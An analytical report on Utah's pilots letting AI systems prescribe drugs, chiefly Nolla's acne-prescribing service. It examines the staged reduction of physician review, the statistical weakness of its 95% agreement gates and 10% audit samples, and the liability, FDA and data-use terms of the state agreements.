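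In all three refill pilots (Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI), the AI may renew only drugs that a licensed physician has already ordered. A physician must write any new prescription and make any change to the dose or to how often the patient takes the drug. The AI must verify the patient's identity and existing prescription, and it may renew each drug only a limited number of times before the patient has to see a Utah-licensed clinician, in person or by telehealth. The Office describes no similar cap on refills for Nolla, so a patient whose acne stays under control might use the service for months without speaking to a clinician.

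The state treats renewing a prescription differently from starting one. For example, Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* lists birth control among the drugs its AI may renew. Doctors also prescribe some of the same pills for acne, but Nolla's AI may not. At renewal, a clinician should already have asked about smoking, blood pressure and any history of blood clots, and the patient has usually taken the pill without serious trouble. An AI starting the pill would have to ask those questions itself and interpret the answers.

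This makes it hard to say which kind of pilot is riskier. Nolla's AI has more opportunities to be wrong because it diagnoses the condition as well as choosing the drug. But a mistaken prescription for acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistaken refill of a drug for diabetes or high blood pressure. The state has balanced a harder decision with safer drugs, which seems reasonable as long as Nolla's list is limited to a few topical drugs, though adding birth control would change that balance.

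### The evidence on Nolla's diagnoses

Stanford Law School described the evidence on Doctronic's performance before its launch as limited, and the public evidence on Nolla's performance is also limited. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, which could mean disagreement in almost 4% of cases, or nearly 20 patients in every 500. The percentage doesn't show whether a disagreement was over the choice between two suitable creams or a missed case of rosacea. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases, but the statement included no error rate or description of the cases.

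Nolla has also registered a study of a diagnostic AI called AIMD.1 with ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of clinical studies (NCT07470463). The study compares the AI with 10 to 30 licensed clinicians and involves no real patients, according to *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry.

In the first part, the AI and the clinicians rank the five most likely diagnoses for single medical images. The collection contains 11,500 to 15,000 images from at least 12 medical specialties, sorted into 48 groups of diseases. Most come from search engines and open-access archives, and about 1,000 come from Nolla. The researchers alter every image, for example by blurring, rotating or stretching it, and a clinician checks the altered image and corrects its label if necessary. In the second part, the AI and the clinicians work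 through 380 to 500 simulated patient interviews based on such images.

The main measure is how often the AI's first choice matches the reference diagnosis. The interviews also include a test for "non-inferiority" with a margin of 5%. If that means percentage points, the AI can be slightly less accurate than the clinicians and still pass, as long as the results make it statistically unlikely that the gap is more than five points.

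The study would provide fairly little evidence about acne. Assuming 70% accuracy, Nolla expects to measure overall accuracy to within about 0.8 percentage points, but each group of diseases has only about 100 to 500 images. If acne is one of the groups, the same calculation gives a margin of about 4 points with 500 images and 9 points with 100. The researchers also crop or mask facial features to protect privacy, whereas Nolla Derm works from a scan of the face. The study tests only diagnosis, so it wouldn't show whether the AI chooses the right drug or follows the hard stops.

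The human side of the comparison looks weak too. Each clinician reviews 10% to 30% of the images and 30% to 50% of the simulated interviews, and the registry entry gives the expected time as 60 to 90 minutes "in aggregate". Even 10% of the smallest planned collection is 1,150 images. A clinician who spent all 90 minutes on images would have less than five seconds for each and no time for the interviews. Unless the time estimate is wrong, the clinicians would have to rush, which would make the AI look better.

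The study began on March 18, 2026 and was due to finish on September 18, according to another copy of the registry entry on ClinicalTrialsFind. That copy dates from May and lists the study as still recruiting. Nolla announced the pilot a little over two weeks after the planned finish date and does not appear to have published any results.

Good results from the study might not apply to the acne pilot, because it is unclear whether the system in the study is the one that now diagnoses acne in Utah. ClinicalTrialsFinder, a third copy, lists "NollaMD agent" as another name for AIMD.1 and describes it as a research system that plays no part in patient care during the study. None of the three copies mentions Nolla Derm.

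## Which rules are relaxed, which still apply, and who is liable

Schedule A of Nolla's agreement lists the rules that the Division will not enforce during the pilot. Neither the Office's FAQ nor the press coverage reproduces it. The closest guide is Schedule A of the Doctronic agreement, which the same two state bodies signed in October 2025. Nolla's schedule must differ in at least one way, because Doctronic's relaxes the rules only for prescription renewals.

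### The relief that Doctronic received

The most important rule is the ban on practicing a licensed profession without a license, which Utah Code's *Unlawful and Unprofessional Conduct* classes as "unlawful conduct." In Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division promises not to enforce this ban, or a related administrative rule, when the AI authorizes renewals as the company's proposal describes. The promise holds only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. If its AI renewed a drug that wasn't on the approved list, the Division could treat that as ordinary unlicensed practice.

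Utah also relaxed parts of its telehealth law for Doctronic. That law is outside Title 58 and sets duties for anyone who treats patients remotely. Before prescribing, a telehealth provider must establish a relationship with the patient and a diagnosis. The law also bans prescribing for a new patient solely on the basis of an online questionnaire. If Doctronic's AI follows the agreed workflow, it satisfies both duties and is exempt from the ban. It doesn't have to keep medical records for patients, and the rule that a provider's license must be active and in good standing doesn't apply to it.

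Similar exemptions would matter more for Nolla, because its patients are new and its AI makes the diagnosis. Nolla may have less need for an exemption from the questionnaire rule, because its app also uses photographs. An exemption from record-keeping would be the most worrying for an injured patient, who would need records to show the software's questions, her answers and the basis for the prescription.

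Doctronic's Schedule A also protects some clinicians. The Division will not act against a provider who works for the company and relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber", as long as that provider does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. This protection covers both unlicensed practice and unprofessional conduct, the usual ground for disciplining a clinician. The schedule lists the conduct rules for several professions but mistakenly places those for physicians and physician assistants in Title 59, Utah's tax code. Its links lead to the correct sections of Title 58, so a court would probably overlook the error.

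The list has no conduct rules for pharmacists. They fill the prescriptions that the AI authorizes, but nothing in Doctronic's schedule expressly protects them if a prescription turns out to be invalid.

Legion Health's agreement has the same basic structure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summarizes it as a waiver of specific enforcement actions by the Division over the use of AI to authorize renewals, with no waiver of liability. Nolla's relief very likely covers the ban on unlicensed practice too, since its AI would otherwise break that ban whenever it prescribed on its own.

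Lawyers have disagreed about how far Utah relaxed its rules. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, a law-firm commentary, called Doctronic's relief "minimal on its face" because it consists largely of one agency's promises not to enforce certain rules. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* described the pilot as "a significant departure from traditional state medical practice controls". Sheppard Mullin's description seems more accurate because the list of relaxed rules, though short, includes the ban on practicing medicine without a license.

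A promise not to enforce a rule does not by itself make breaking the rule lawful. Unlicensed practice is generally a crime in Utah, and no prosecutor signed Doctronic's agreement. In practice, the company faces little risk of prosecution while it complies, because the agreement's schedule states that it "may" use its AI to authorize renewals. Nolla's position is stronger still, because the 2026 amendments include such permission in the definition of regulatory mitigation.

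### The laws that stay in force

Section 4 of Nolla's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy limits the relief to the services described in Schedule B. Like the act, it leaves in force every law that the parties haven't expressly waived. Those laws include Utah's requirement to tell people when they are dealing with AI in a regulated occupation. They also include consumer protection law, so the licensing relief would be no defense if Nolla's app advertised a cure it couldn't deliver.

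The section also covers changes in the law. If the Legislature decided midway through the pilot that a physician must approve every first prescription, for example, the Office could require the parties to amend the contract. If Doctronic and the state couldn't agree on new terms, their contract would end as of the day the new law took effect. Nolla's relief would last until that day or until the parties either signed an amendment or agreed that "no amendment can be reached", whichever came later.

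A contract can't override a later statute that forbids what the contract permits, and the Office can end the agreement at any time. Nolla therefore can't count on prolonging its relief by refusing to admit that the talks have failed, even though the clause, read literally, would allow it. The clause is more useful to Nolla when a new law only casts doubt on part of the agreement, because the service can continue while the parties rewrite the agreement.

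### The physician whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription in the pilot carries the name of its prescriber of record, the physician under whose license it is issued. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in the refill pilots, a physician approves each order either directly or through a protocol that physicians have set for the AI. The Office doesn't give this explanation for Nolla, but some version of it must apply once the AI starts issuing prescriptions itself.

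Standing orders in medicine already work in a similar way. A physician can sign an order that lets nurses vaccinate any adult who passes a checklist, without the physician seeing each patient first. The physician takes responsibility for the checklist, and the nurse applies it. However, the nurse is also a licensed professional who may notice something the checklist doesn't cover. In Nolla's pilot, the software applies the protocol, and the patient may be the only human involved.

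The arrangement is easy to defend in Stage 1, because two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out. It is much harder to defend in Stage 3, when a physician will review a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving an escalation or a side effect, ABC News reported. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 50 of those cases involve an escalation or a side effect. Physicians would review at most 150 cases, so at least 850 prescriptions would carry a physician's name without any physician having looked at the case. Physicians would normally review even the sampled cases only after the prescriptions had gone out.

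The Office tells patients that when it authorizes an AI to support diagnosis, a licensed clinician reviews the work "before it changes anyone's care". That is true of Stage 1, but it can't be true of the later stages, in which the AI issues prescriptions directly. The Office adds that pilots move out of supervision based on evidence, so it may have meant to describe only how pilots begin. A patient who read only the statement about clinician review would expect more supervision than the later stages provide.

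Doctronic's Schedule A stops the Division from disciplining a physician for unprofessional conduct when the physician only serves as the named prescriber. This contradicts the Office's statement that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Having a name on the prescription should at least give patients someone to hold accountable, through a complaint to the Division or a lawsuit. But if Nolla's schedule has the same clause, the Division has already agreed not to act on a complaint against a physician who only served in that role.

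The condition attached to that protection also gives named prescribers a reason to limit their professional risk by doing as little as possible. A named prescriber who takes a call from a worried pharmacist has interacted with another health care provider, and so seems to lose the protection for that case. The drafters probably wanted ordinary standards to apply whenever a clinician actually gave care, which makes sense. The physicians who review Nolla's cases would probably stay under ordinary standards, because reviewing a case goes beyond lending a name to it.

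A patient whose complaint failed could still win a lawsuit, but malpractice claims generally depend on a treating relationship, and a physician who had never seen the patient or her file might argue that there wasn't one. The patient could reply that she received the drug only because the physician's license backed the prescription. I expect a court would give that argument some weight, but the case would be unusual.

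### Whose prescription it is under federal law

Utah cannot relax federal law on who may prescribe. Under section 353(b) of Title 21 of the US Code, a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of a practitioner licensed by law to administer it. Congress leaves it to the states to decide who holds such a license, but the Office says that an agreement is not a license. If so, Nolla's AI can't be the licensed practitioner, and the prescription has to be the physician's.

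In Stage 1, a physician plainly prescribes the drug. In the later stages, Nolla would have to argue that a physician who approves a protocol in advance has prescribed every drug the software later selects under it. Standing orders, such as those that let nurses give vaccines using a checklist, support this argument. But the software has more to judge than the nurse does, because it must decide from photographs whether the patient has acne at all. Doctronic has a somewhat stronger case, because a licensed practitioner has already written a prescription for the same drug.

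In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act, which would let an AI count as a prescribing practitioner if a state authorized it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. The bill would be unnecessary if existing law clearly allowed an AI to prescribe, but its introduction doesn't prove that existing law forbids it.

A pharmacy that dispenses a drug without a valid prescription can face penalties, because federal law treats the drug as misbranded. KSL reported that Nolla's prescriptions can go to a local pharmacy or directly to patients. If a mail-order pharmacy in another state filled one, that state's rules could also apply, and Utah has no power to relax them. Most states' pharmacy and medical practice acts assume a licensed human prescriber, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an article by the law firm Quarles.

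### Whether the app is a medical device

Federal law defines a medical device broadly enough to include software intended to diagnose or treat a disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in section 360j(o) of Title 21, but only if the software supports a health care professional's decision, lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, and does not analyze medical images.

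Nolla's app seems to fail on both counts. It uses a scan of the patient's face to choose a treatment. The picture's only purpose is to assess a disease, so the company would seem to have a weak argument that a phone picture isn't a medical image in the way an X-ray is. Even if that argument succeeded, the app would still have to meet the other conditions. From Stage 2 onward, the software issues the prescription itself, so no professional reviews the basis for its recommendation before the patient gets the drug.

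Falling outside the exemption doesn't mean Nolla has broken the law. The FDA lets many low-risk devices onto the market without prior review, and sometimes chooses not to enforce its requirements against low-risk software. The questions about FDA review that Sara Gerke raised with ASCO AI in Oncology therefore remain open. Press accounts of the launch don't report any FDA clearance.

The Office says its agreements concern only state professional practice law and do not interfere with the FDA's authority over software and devices. It also says it coordinates with federal partners, but it doesn't say whether the FDA has looked at Nolla. Section 6(D)(2) of Nolla's agreement lets the Office ask to see the company's federal permits but doesn't identify any that Nolla needs, so Nolla is the first to judge whether it needs one.

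When the Doctronic pilot became public, Mole (2026) reported in *AI starts autonomously writing prescription refills in Utah* that it was unclear whether the FDA would step in, although the agency has said that it can regulate devices that diagnose or treat disease. Its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, seemed more interested in speeding up the technology. Dinsmore noted that the department was asking the public how it could accelerate the use of AI in clinical care. A friendly administration lowers the chance of enforcement against Nolla, but it doesn't change the statute, and a later administration could take a different view.

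### What the contracts promise injured patients

The Office assures patients that they "retain all traditional civil, criminal, and medical malpractice legal remedies", but one of the two contracts supports that assurance more strongly than the other.

| Point | Doctronic's agreement | Nolla's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | A person "harmed" by the AI or by using it | A user or third party "physically harmed" by using the AI |
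| Opening exception | None | "Except as related to the relief granted in this Agreement" |
| Remedies preserved | "any legal remedies" | "any legally available remedy" under laws not expressly waived or modified |
| State body left out | The Division | The Division |
| Ban on liability disclaimers in user terms | None in the main contract | Yes, in Section 6(B)(3) |

The word "physically" narrows the clause but doesn't abolish claims for other kinds of harm. Patients did not sign the agreement, and a company and a state agency normally can't waive other people's rights. Section 4(C) also keeps Nolla subject to every law that the contract doesn't expressly waive. Nolla's lawyers could argue that by preserving claims for physical harm, the parties meant to exclude the rest. Section 4(C) is a good answer to that argument, but the argument wouldn't arise under Doctronic's wording.

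The opening exception may weaken a patient's case more. Courts often treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence, so a patient might argue that Nolla was negligent by letting an unlicensed system practice medicine. Nolla could reply that this claim relates to the relief, since the state had agreed to set the licensing rule aside. The patient would then have to show that the care itself was poor, for instance because the AI ignored one of her answers. Most malpractice cases depend on showing poor care anyway, so the exception would weaken many claims but not defeat them.

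The exception could also be read more broadly. The relief allows the AI to diagnose and prescribe, so almost every injury from the service is "related to" it in some sense. A court would probably reject this reading, partly because the clause would then protect almost nobody, and the Office clearly doesn't intend it. But the Office's assurance is in an FAQ rather than in the contract. Doctronic's contract has a clause making it the entire agreement between the parties, and if Nolla's has one too, the FAQ would be of limited help in interpreting the contract. The parties could remove the doubt by restoring Doctronic's wording.

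### Disclaimers and insurance

Nolla's patients get one protection that the main body of Doctronic's contract lacks. Under Section 6(B)(3), Nolla's user terms may not "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" resulting from the AI's authorized outputs. The Office's FAQ describes this as a ban on "broadly" disclaiming liability for medical harm, but the contract bars narrow limits too. Nolla also had to submit its terms to the Office before the pilot began.

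The ban has gaps. It doesn't mention arbitration, so Nolla might still be able to require patients to take claims to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It also covers only outputs "authorized under this Agreement". Suppose the AI prescribed tretinoin to a patient who had said she was pregnant. The agreement doesn't authorize that prescription, so on a literal reading Nolla could disclaim liability for one of the worst mistakes its AI could make. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, and Nolla would probably also lose its relief from the licensing laws.

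The right to sue does little for patients if the company can't pay damages. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, participants must either self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers clinical risks from AI before they enroll any patients. Without explicit coverage, an insurer could argue that an ordinary malpractice policy covers a physician's decisions but not a program's.

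Self-insurance is the weaker option because the company pays claims out of its own money. A single serious malpractice award could take a large share of Nolla's $4.5 million in seed funding. The Office's FAQ doesn't specify a minimum amount of coverage or which option Nolla chose.

Under its contract with Utah, Doctronic must hold the Office and the Division harmless from claims arising from its pilot. If Nolla made the same promise, a patient's lawsuit against the state over the acne pilot would in effect be another claim on Nolla's money.

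### Patient data and advertising

Section 6(E) of Nolla's agreement forbids the company to sell, lease, license or otherwise transfer patients' data to third parties, including metadata derived from it. Nolla may share data with:

- technical providers, such as cloud hosts, that act strictly on its behalf;
- Utah pharmacists, pharmacies and treating providers, as far as they need it to fill prescriptions or deliver care;
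- the Office, the Division and auditors whom the Office has vetted;
- courts and agencies, when the law or a subpoena requires it; and
- anyone the patient chooses, with explicit consent.

Individual records sent to outside evaluators must not identify the patient, which is difficult for a service built on face scans. An evaluator who receives only masked photographs, or none, may not be able to tell whether the AI graded the acne correctly.

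These limits restrict who may receive the data more than what Nolla may do with it. Doctronic's agreement bans Doctronic from using patient data for advertising or other commercial purposes, even with identifying details removed. Section 6(E) of Nolla's agreement contains no such ban. It lets Nolla advertise a specific product to a patient who is using the AI, as long as the company clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship or business tie.

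For example, the app might prescribe clindamycin and then show the patient a sponsored benzoyl peroxide wash. The suggestion could be medically sound, but the patient would have trouble telling how much the sponsorship influenced it. Federal health privacy law and the privacy terms in Nolla's proposal may further restrict this kind of targeting.

### A skin injury, a missed diagnosis and a data leak

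Suppose a patient tells the app about a skin condition that makes tretinoin a poor choice, but the app prescribes it anyway, and the drug burns her face and leaves lasting marks. Because she has suffered physical harm, Section 4(D) preserves her claim, and Nolla can't rely on a disclaimer in its user terms. She would still have to prove carelessness, because tretinoin can irritate skin even when a dermatologist prescribes it. Her best evidence would be that the software broke its own protocol by ignoring her answer. That would also put the prescription outside the services the state agreed to allow, which would make it harder for Nolla to rely on the relief.

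A missed diagnosis is a harder case. If a man has a melanoma on his cheek, the app might grade his acne and prescribe a cream without warning him about the dark spot in the photographs. He would have to show that he was "physically harmed as a result of using" the app, even though the cancer injured him, not the cream. He would probably argue that the app's reassurance delayed his treatment and let the cancer grow. Nolla could answer that its AI is allowed to diagnose only acne and that the company never offered to look for cancer. But a dermatologist who examined the same cheek would be expected to notice the spot, and Nolla's service takes the place of that visit.

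If a surgeon removed the melanoma in time, the only harm to the man might be lost money and some months of worry. Section 4(D) does not mention such a claim, so he would have to rely on the general law that Section 4(C) leaves in force. The ban on disclaimers should still help him, because it covers "medical" as well as physical harm.

The contract protects patients least after a data leak. If hackers published patients' face scans and medical histories, nobody would be physically harmed, so Section 4(D) wouldn't apply. The ban on disclaimers probably wouldn't apply either, since a leak isn't an output of the AI. Nolla's user terms might therefore limit what the company owes patients. The insurance the Office describes covers clinical risks, which may not include a breach of privacy.

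If their data leaked, patients would have to rely on privacy and consumer law, which the Office says applies just as it would without the agreement. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets regulators penalize a company but doesn't let patients sue under it. Patients would need a claim under state law, such as negligence, and would have to prove what harm the leak had caused them. Section 6(F) of Nolla's contract requires reasonable protection against leaks, including separate systems for testing and live use. If Nolla failed to provide that protection, the state could act on the breach of contract, and the failure might help patients show that the company had been careless.

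## The conditions for reducing physician review

Nolla's pilot starts with two physicians approving every prescription and may reach a point where physicians check only about one in ten. The Office's FAQ and the company's launch post, as quoted by ABC News, describe three stages of review:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The first 100 | Up to 500 | No reported limit |
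| Minimum length | Four weeks | Eight weeks | None reported |
| Physician review | Two Utah-licensed physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | A physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect |
| What the patient has before a physician looks | No prescription | The drug, for up to about a week | The drug, for up to about a month or for the whole treatment |

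In Stage 1, both physicians must agree to a drug before the patient gets it. The Office's FAQ gives no time limit for their decisions.

In Stage 2, the prescription goes out immediately. If the physician reviews cases every Friday, a patient who gets tretinoin on a Saturday could use it for six nights before the physician reviews her case. The physician could then stop the treatment, but her skin may already be irritated. If 500 patients joined evenly over eight weeks, about 63 would receive prescriptions each week, so a software fault could affect dozens of people before the first review.

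In Stage 3, a patient whose case is in the monthly sample might wait several weeks for a physician to review it. Physicians will never review most of the other cases unless the patient asks for a physician, reports a side effect or stops improving.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes the stages differently, with one physician in Stage 1, daily reviews in Stage 2 and a weekly sample in Stage 3. The daily reviews may be compatible with the table, since they would meet a requirement to review cases "at least weekly". They would cut the number of prescriptions waiting for a physician from about 63 to about 9. But the table and the article conflict on the number of physicians in Stage 1. The state and the company both say there are two, so that figure is more reliable.

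### The four gates

Nolla needs to meet at least four conditions to move to a lighter stage:

- The AI and the physicians agree in at least 95% of cases.
- The AI has missed no hard stops.
- No patient has had a serious adverse event.
- The state has approved the move in writing.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the conditions on agreement and hard stops for the move from Stage 1 to Stage 2. Nolla's post, as quoted by ABC News, lists the conditions on agreement, adverse events and written approval for both that move and the move to Stage 3. The post introduces the safety targets with "including", so there may be more. It is unclear whether the rule on hard stops also applies to the move to Stage 3. If it doesn't, missing a hard stop in Stage 2 wouldn't automatically keep the AI from advancing, although the Office could still refuse its approval.

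A company that meets the targets may only "apply to advance", so the four-week and eight-week periods are minimums. Doctronic's first phase lasted longer than either. Its pilot launched in December 2025, and the Utah Department of Commerce wrote on April 21, 2026, that the pilot was still in its first phase.

None of the four published conditions concerns whether patients' acne improved. This is understandable in Stage 1, because topical acne drugs usually take two to three months to show their full effect. But by the end of Stage 2, the earliest patients will have had at least twelve weeks of treatment, which is long enough to compare their photographs. The state could therefore have made improvement a condition for entering Stage 3.

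The condition on adverse events also depends on how long patients have used the drug. Someone who joins on the last day of Stage 1 counts as a patient without a serious adverse event after only a day of treatment. Serious reactions to these creams are rare, so 100 patients would probably have none even if the AI chose treatments somewhat less well than a dermatologist.

### "Hundreds of cases" and 100 patients

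According to the Office's FAQ, a pilot must show 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" before it can enter Stage 2. In Nolla's post, Stage 1 includes only 100 patients. The two figures are consistent only if cases are counted differently from patients, or if Stage 1 continues past the hundredth patient.

The most sensible explanation is that the Office also counts people the AI refuses a prescription as cases. If 250 people applied and the AI turned away or referred 150 of them because of severe acne, pregnancy or some other reason, Nolla would have 250 cases but only 100 patients with prescriptions. This would also make more sense of the test for missed hard stops, which is about people who should not get a prescription.

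Counting each physician verdict or patient check-in as a separate case would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Two physicians reviewing 100 prescriptions produce 200 verdicts, and 100 patients who check in weekly for four weeks produce 400 check-ins. If the software mistakes one patient's rosacea for acne, it will probably make the same mistake a week later, so four check-ins with her provide much less evidence than one assessment each of four patients.

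Stage 1 might also last longer than it takes to enroll 100 patients. If 100 people enrolled in the first week, three weeks of the minimum duration would remain. Nolla could make new applicants wait, or the two physicians could continue to approve every prescription, which would add to the number of cases. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Stage 1 "is limited to 100 patients", which suggests that new applicants would wait. The FAQ also covers Expect Fitness, so it may be describing care pathway pilots in general.

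The Office could settle this by publishing its definition of a case. The definition matters because a passing score on 300 separate patients would be much stronger evidence than one on 100.

### When the two physicians disagree

Two physicians review each prescription in Stage 1, so the parties need a rule for when one approves and the other refuses. The Office's FAQ sets the 95% threshold but doesn't include such a rule, and neither do the passages of Nolla's post that ABC News quoted.

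The choice of rule could decide whether Nolla passes. Suppose that in 100 cases, both physicians approve the AI's prescription 92 times, they split 6 times, and both refuse it twice. The same verdicts then produce different scores:

| Rule for counting agreement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians must agree with the AI | 92% | Fail |
| Each physician's verdict counts separately | 190 of 200, or 95% | Pass |
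| One physician's agreement is enough | 98% | Pass |
| A third physician decides the split cases | 92% to 98% | Pass if the third physician sides with the AI at least 3 times out of 6 |

Requiring both to agree fits best with how Stage 1 works. A prescription needs two approvals to go out, so it would be odd to count a prescription that a physician blocked as a success for the AI.

However, an AI can fail under this strict rule because the physicians disagree with each other. In the example, they split in 6 cases, so the AI could not have scored above 94% even if both had approved everything else. If dermatologists often make different reasonable choices between tretinoin and azelaic acid, a human colleague might not reach 95% under this rule either. Publishing how often the two physicians agreed would make it possible to tell whether a low score came from a weak AI or from cases that are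 hard to judge.

The parties also need to define what counts as agreement between the physician and the AI. A physician might accept the AI's choice of tretinoin but halve its strength. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls for tracking both the share of eligible requests "approved without modification" and the overall rate of agreement between physician and AI. Nolla's 95% could refer to either measure.

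Finally, the Office requires "sustained" agreement without saying over what period. If Nolla treated 25 patients a week, the AI could score 92% in one week (23 of 25) and still reach 97% over four weeks. It would meet a 95% threshold measured over all four weeks, but not one measured each week.

### What a passing score would show

A score of 95% from a limited number of cases is an estimate of how often physicians would agree with the AI over a very large number of similar patients. If they agree in 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval, a standard range for that true rate, runs from about 89% to 98%. If they agree in 285 of 300 cases, which is also 95%, the range narrows to about 92% to 97%.

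The same arithmetic gives the chance that an AI of a given quality would pass. This table assumes that the cases are independent and that the AI needs at least 95 agreements in 100, or 285 in 300:

| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing with 100 cases | Chance of passing with 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 92% | 18% | 3% |
| 95% | 62% | 57% |
| 97% | 92% | 98% |

With 100 cases, the gate would stop most systems whose true agreement rate is 90%, but nearly one in five systems at 92% would pass. It would also stop more than a third of systems at 95%. A company that wants to be confident of passing therefore needs a system well above the threshold. Nolla reported agreement of more than 96% before the launch. If that holds in Utah, the AI will probably pass, though it could fail by chance.

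Allowing repeat attempts would make the benchmark easier to meet. The Office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance", but it doesn't say whether a company may try again with new patients. A system with a true rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of passing on each batch of 100, and about a 45% chance of passing at least once in three batches. The Office could reduce this problem by pooling the cases from every attempt.

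The rule on hard stops allows no errors, but a perfect record doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate of missed stops were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 relevant cases (0.97^100). By the usual statistical standard, a clean record is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3% after 100 cases, and up to about 1% after 300.

The word "relevant" matters because only people who should trigger a hard stop can test whether it works. A healthy 30-year-old with mild acne provides no evidence about whether the AI would turn away a pregnant patient. If only 10 of the first 100 applicants should have triggered a stop, catching all 10 would still be consistent with an AI that misses up to 26% of such people.

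The company could fill much of this gap before treating anyone by testing the software on thousands of invented questionnaires in which patients say they are pregnant or under 18. Fixed rules should handle those almost perfectly. The cut-off for severe acne is harder to test this way because the software has to grade photographs, so the company would need many real images of severe acne to show that the software can recognize it.

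### Why agreement differs from correctness

The 95% figure measures whether physicians accept the AI's recommendations, which can differ from whether its diagnoses are right. In a study that Doctronic cites in its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic's AI and human clinicians assessed the same 500 urgent-care telehealth cases. Their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases, but their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%.

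By these figures, the AI and the clinician differed on the diagnosis in 95 cases but on the treatment plan in only 4, so in at least 91 cases they agreed on treatment despite disagreeing on the diagnosis. That may do little harm if rest and fluids suit both conditions, but an evaluator who looked only at treatment would miss nearly all of the disagreements about diagnosis.

The same problem could arise with acne, on a smaller scale. Because azelaic acid also treats rosacea, a physician who suspects rosacea could approve the AI's prescription while thinking its diagnosis is wrong. Nolla could count this as agreement if reviewers don't judge the diagnosis separately. They should, because a wrong diagnosis could matter if the patient later needs a different drug.

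The physician can also be wrong. Experts who reviewed the cases in Doctronic's study where the diagnoses differed judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, a condition based on agreement penalizes an AI as much for correcting a doctor as for making a mistake.

A more serious problem is that the AI and the reviewer see the same evidence, so they may make the same mistake. Both would miss an unrecognized pregnancy or deep nodules on a patient's back, and their agreement would count as a success in the pilot.

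A physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve it because it looks reasonable, even if she would have chosen something else. Asking her to choose a treatment first would be a stricter but slower test. The Office says that physicians must review and approve the AI's prescriptions, which doesn't require them to make their own choice first.

#### What a second physician adds

Two physicians can catch many more faulty prescriptions than one if their mistakes are unrelated. If each catches 80%, both would miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. But some problems are hard for any reviewer to see. If a blurred photograph hides the problem from the first physician, the second will probably miss it too.

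The second reviewer also lets the state measure how much doctors differ on the same patients. With only one physician, the state can't tell whether a disagreement with the AI reflects a bad recommendation or that physician's preferences. Stage 2 seems to have only one reviewer per case, because Nolla's post mentions only "a physician." If so, a 95% score in Stage 2 would mean something different from the same score under a strict rule in Stage 1.

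The Office calls the Stage 1 reviewers "two independent Utah-licensed physicians". Nolla says that they review "independently", which suggests that they work separately from each other. The Office may also mean that they are independent of the company, but its FAQ doesn't make this clear. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is part of the physician team overseeing the pilot, but this doesn't mean that he reviews individual prescriptions. If he or other physicians paid by Nolla do, their reviews will count toward the agreement rate that Nolla needs to advance.

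### What a 10% sample would find

Suppose that in one month of Stage 3, the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions, and 7 of them are faulty in a way that causes no side effect or escalation. Physicians review a random 10%. The sample has a 90% chance of missing any given faulty prescription and about a 48% chance (0.9^7) of missing all 7, so physicians have about a 52% chance of reviewing at least one. With 22 faulty prescriptions, that chance rises to about 90%.

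These are the chances that a physician opens a faulty case, not that they recognize the fault. If physicians recognized half of the faults they saw, their chance of finding at least one of the 7 would fall to about 30%.

Repeated sampling helps catch faults that keep occurring. If 7 faulty prescriptions went out every month, the chance of at least one appearing in the samples within three months would be about 89%, though 21 patients would have received them by then. If a fault affected one patient a month, the chance after nine months would be about 61%. Stage 3 can't last much longer than nine months within the first year of the pilot, so the samples could easily miss a rare fault.

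Patients will probably report some problems themselves, such as a cream that burns their face, and physicians review every case with a side effect. The sample matters most for errors that patients don't notice, such as treating rosacea as acne or giving a weak treatment to someone whose acne is likely to leave scars.

The calculation also depends on random selection. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the last phase of Doctronic's pilot as "random sampling", but the Office's FAQ says only that Nolla's monthly audits must cover at least 10% of volume. Nolla could meet that minimum by auditing only easy cases, but it would learn very little. A random sample would be more useful if Nolla added every case with a severity score close to the cut-off of 3.5.

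### What returns the pilot to full review

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists three events that stop the AI from prescribing on its own: a critical system failure, a data breach, and a severe adverse event. Nolla must report any of these to the state within 24 hours. The report triggers an immediate pause, and the service returns to "100% human physician review". Pausing after a data breach makes sense because the breach may mean that someone has tampered with the system or its records, even though it is little evidence of whether the AI can treat acne.

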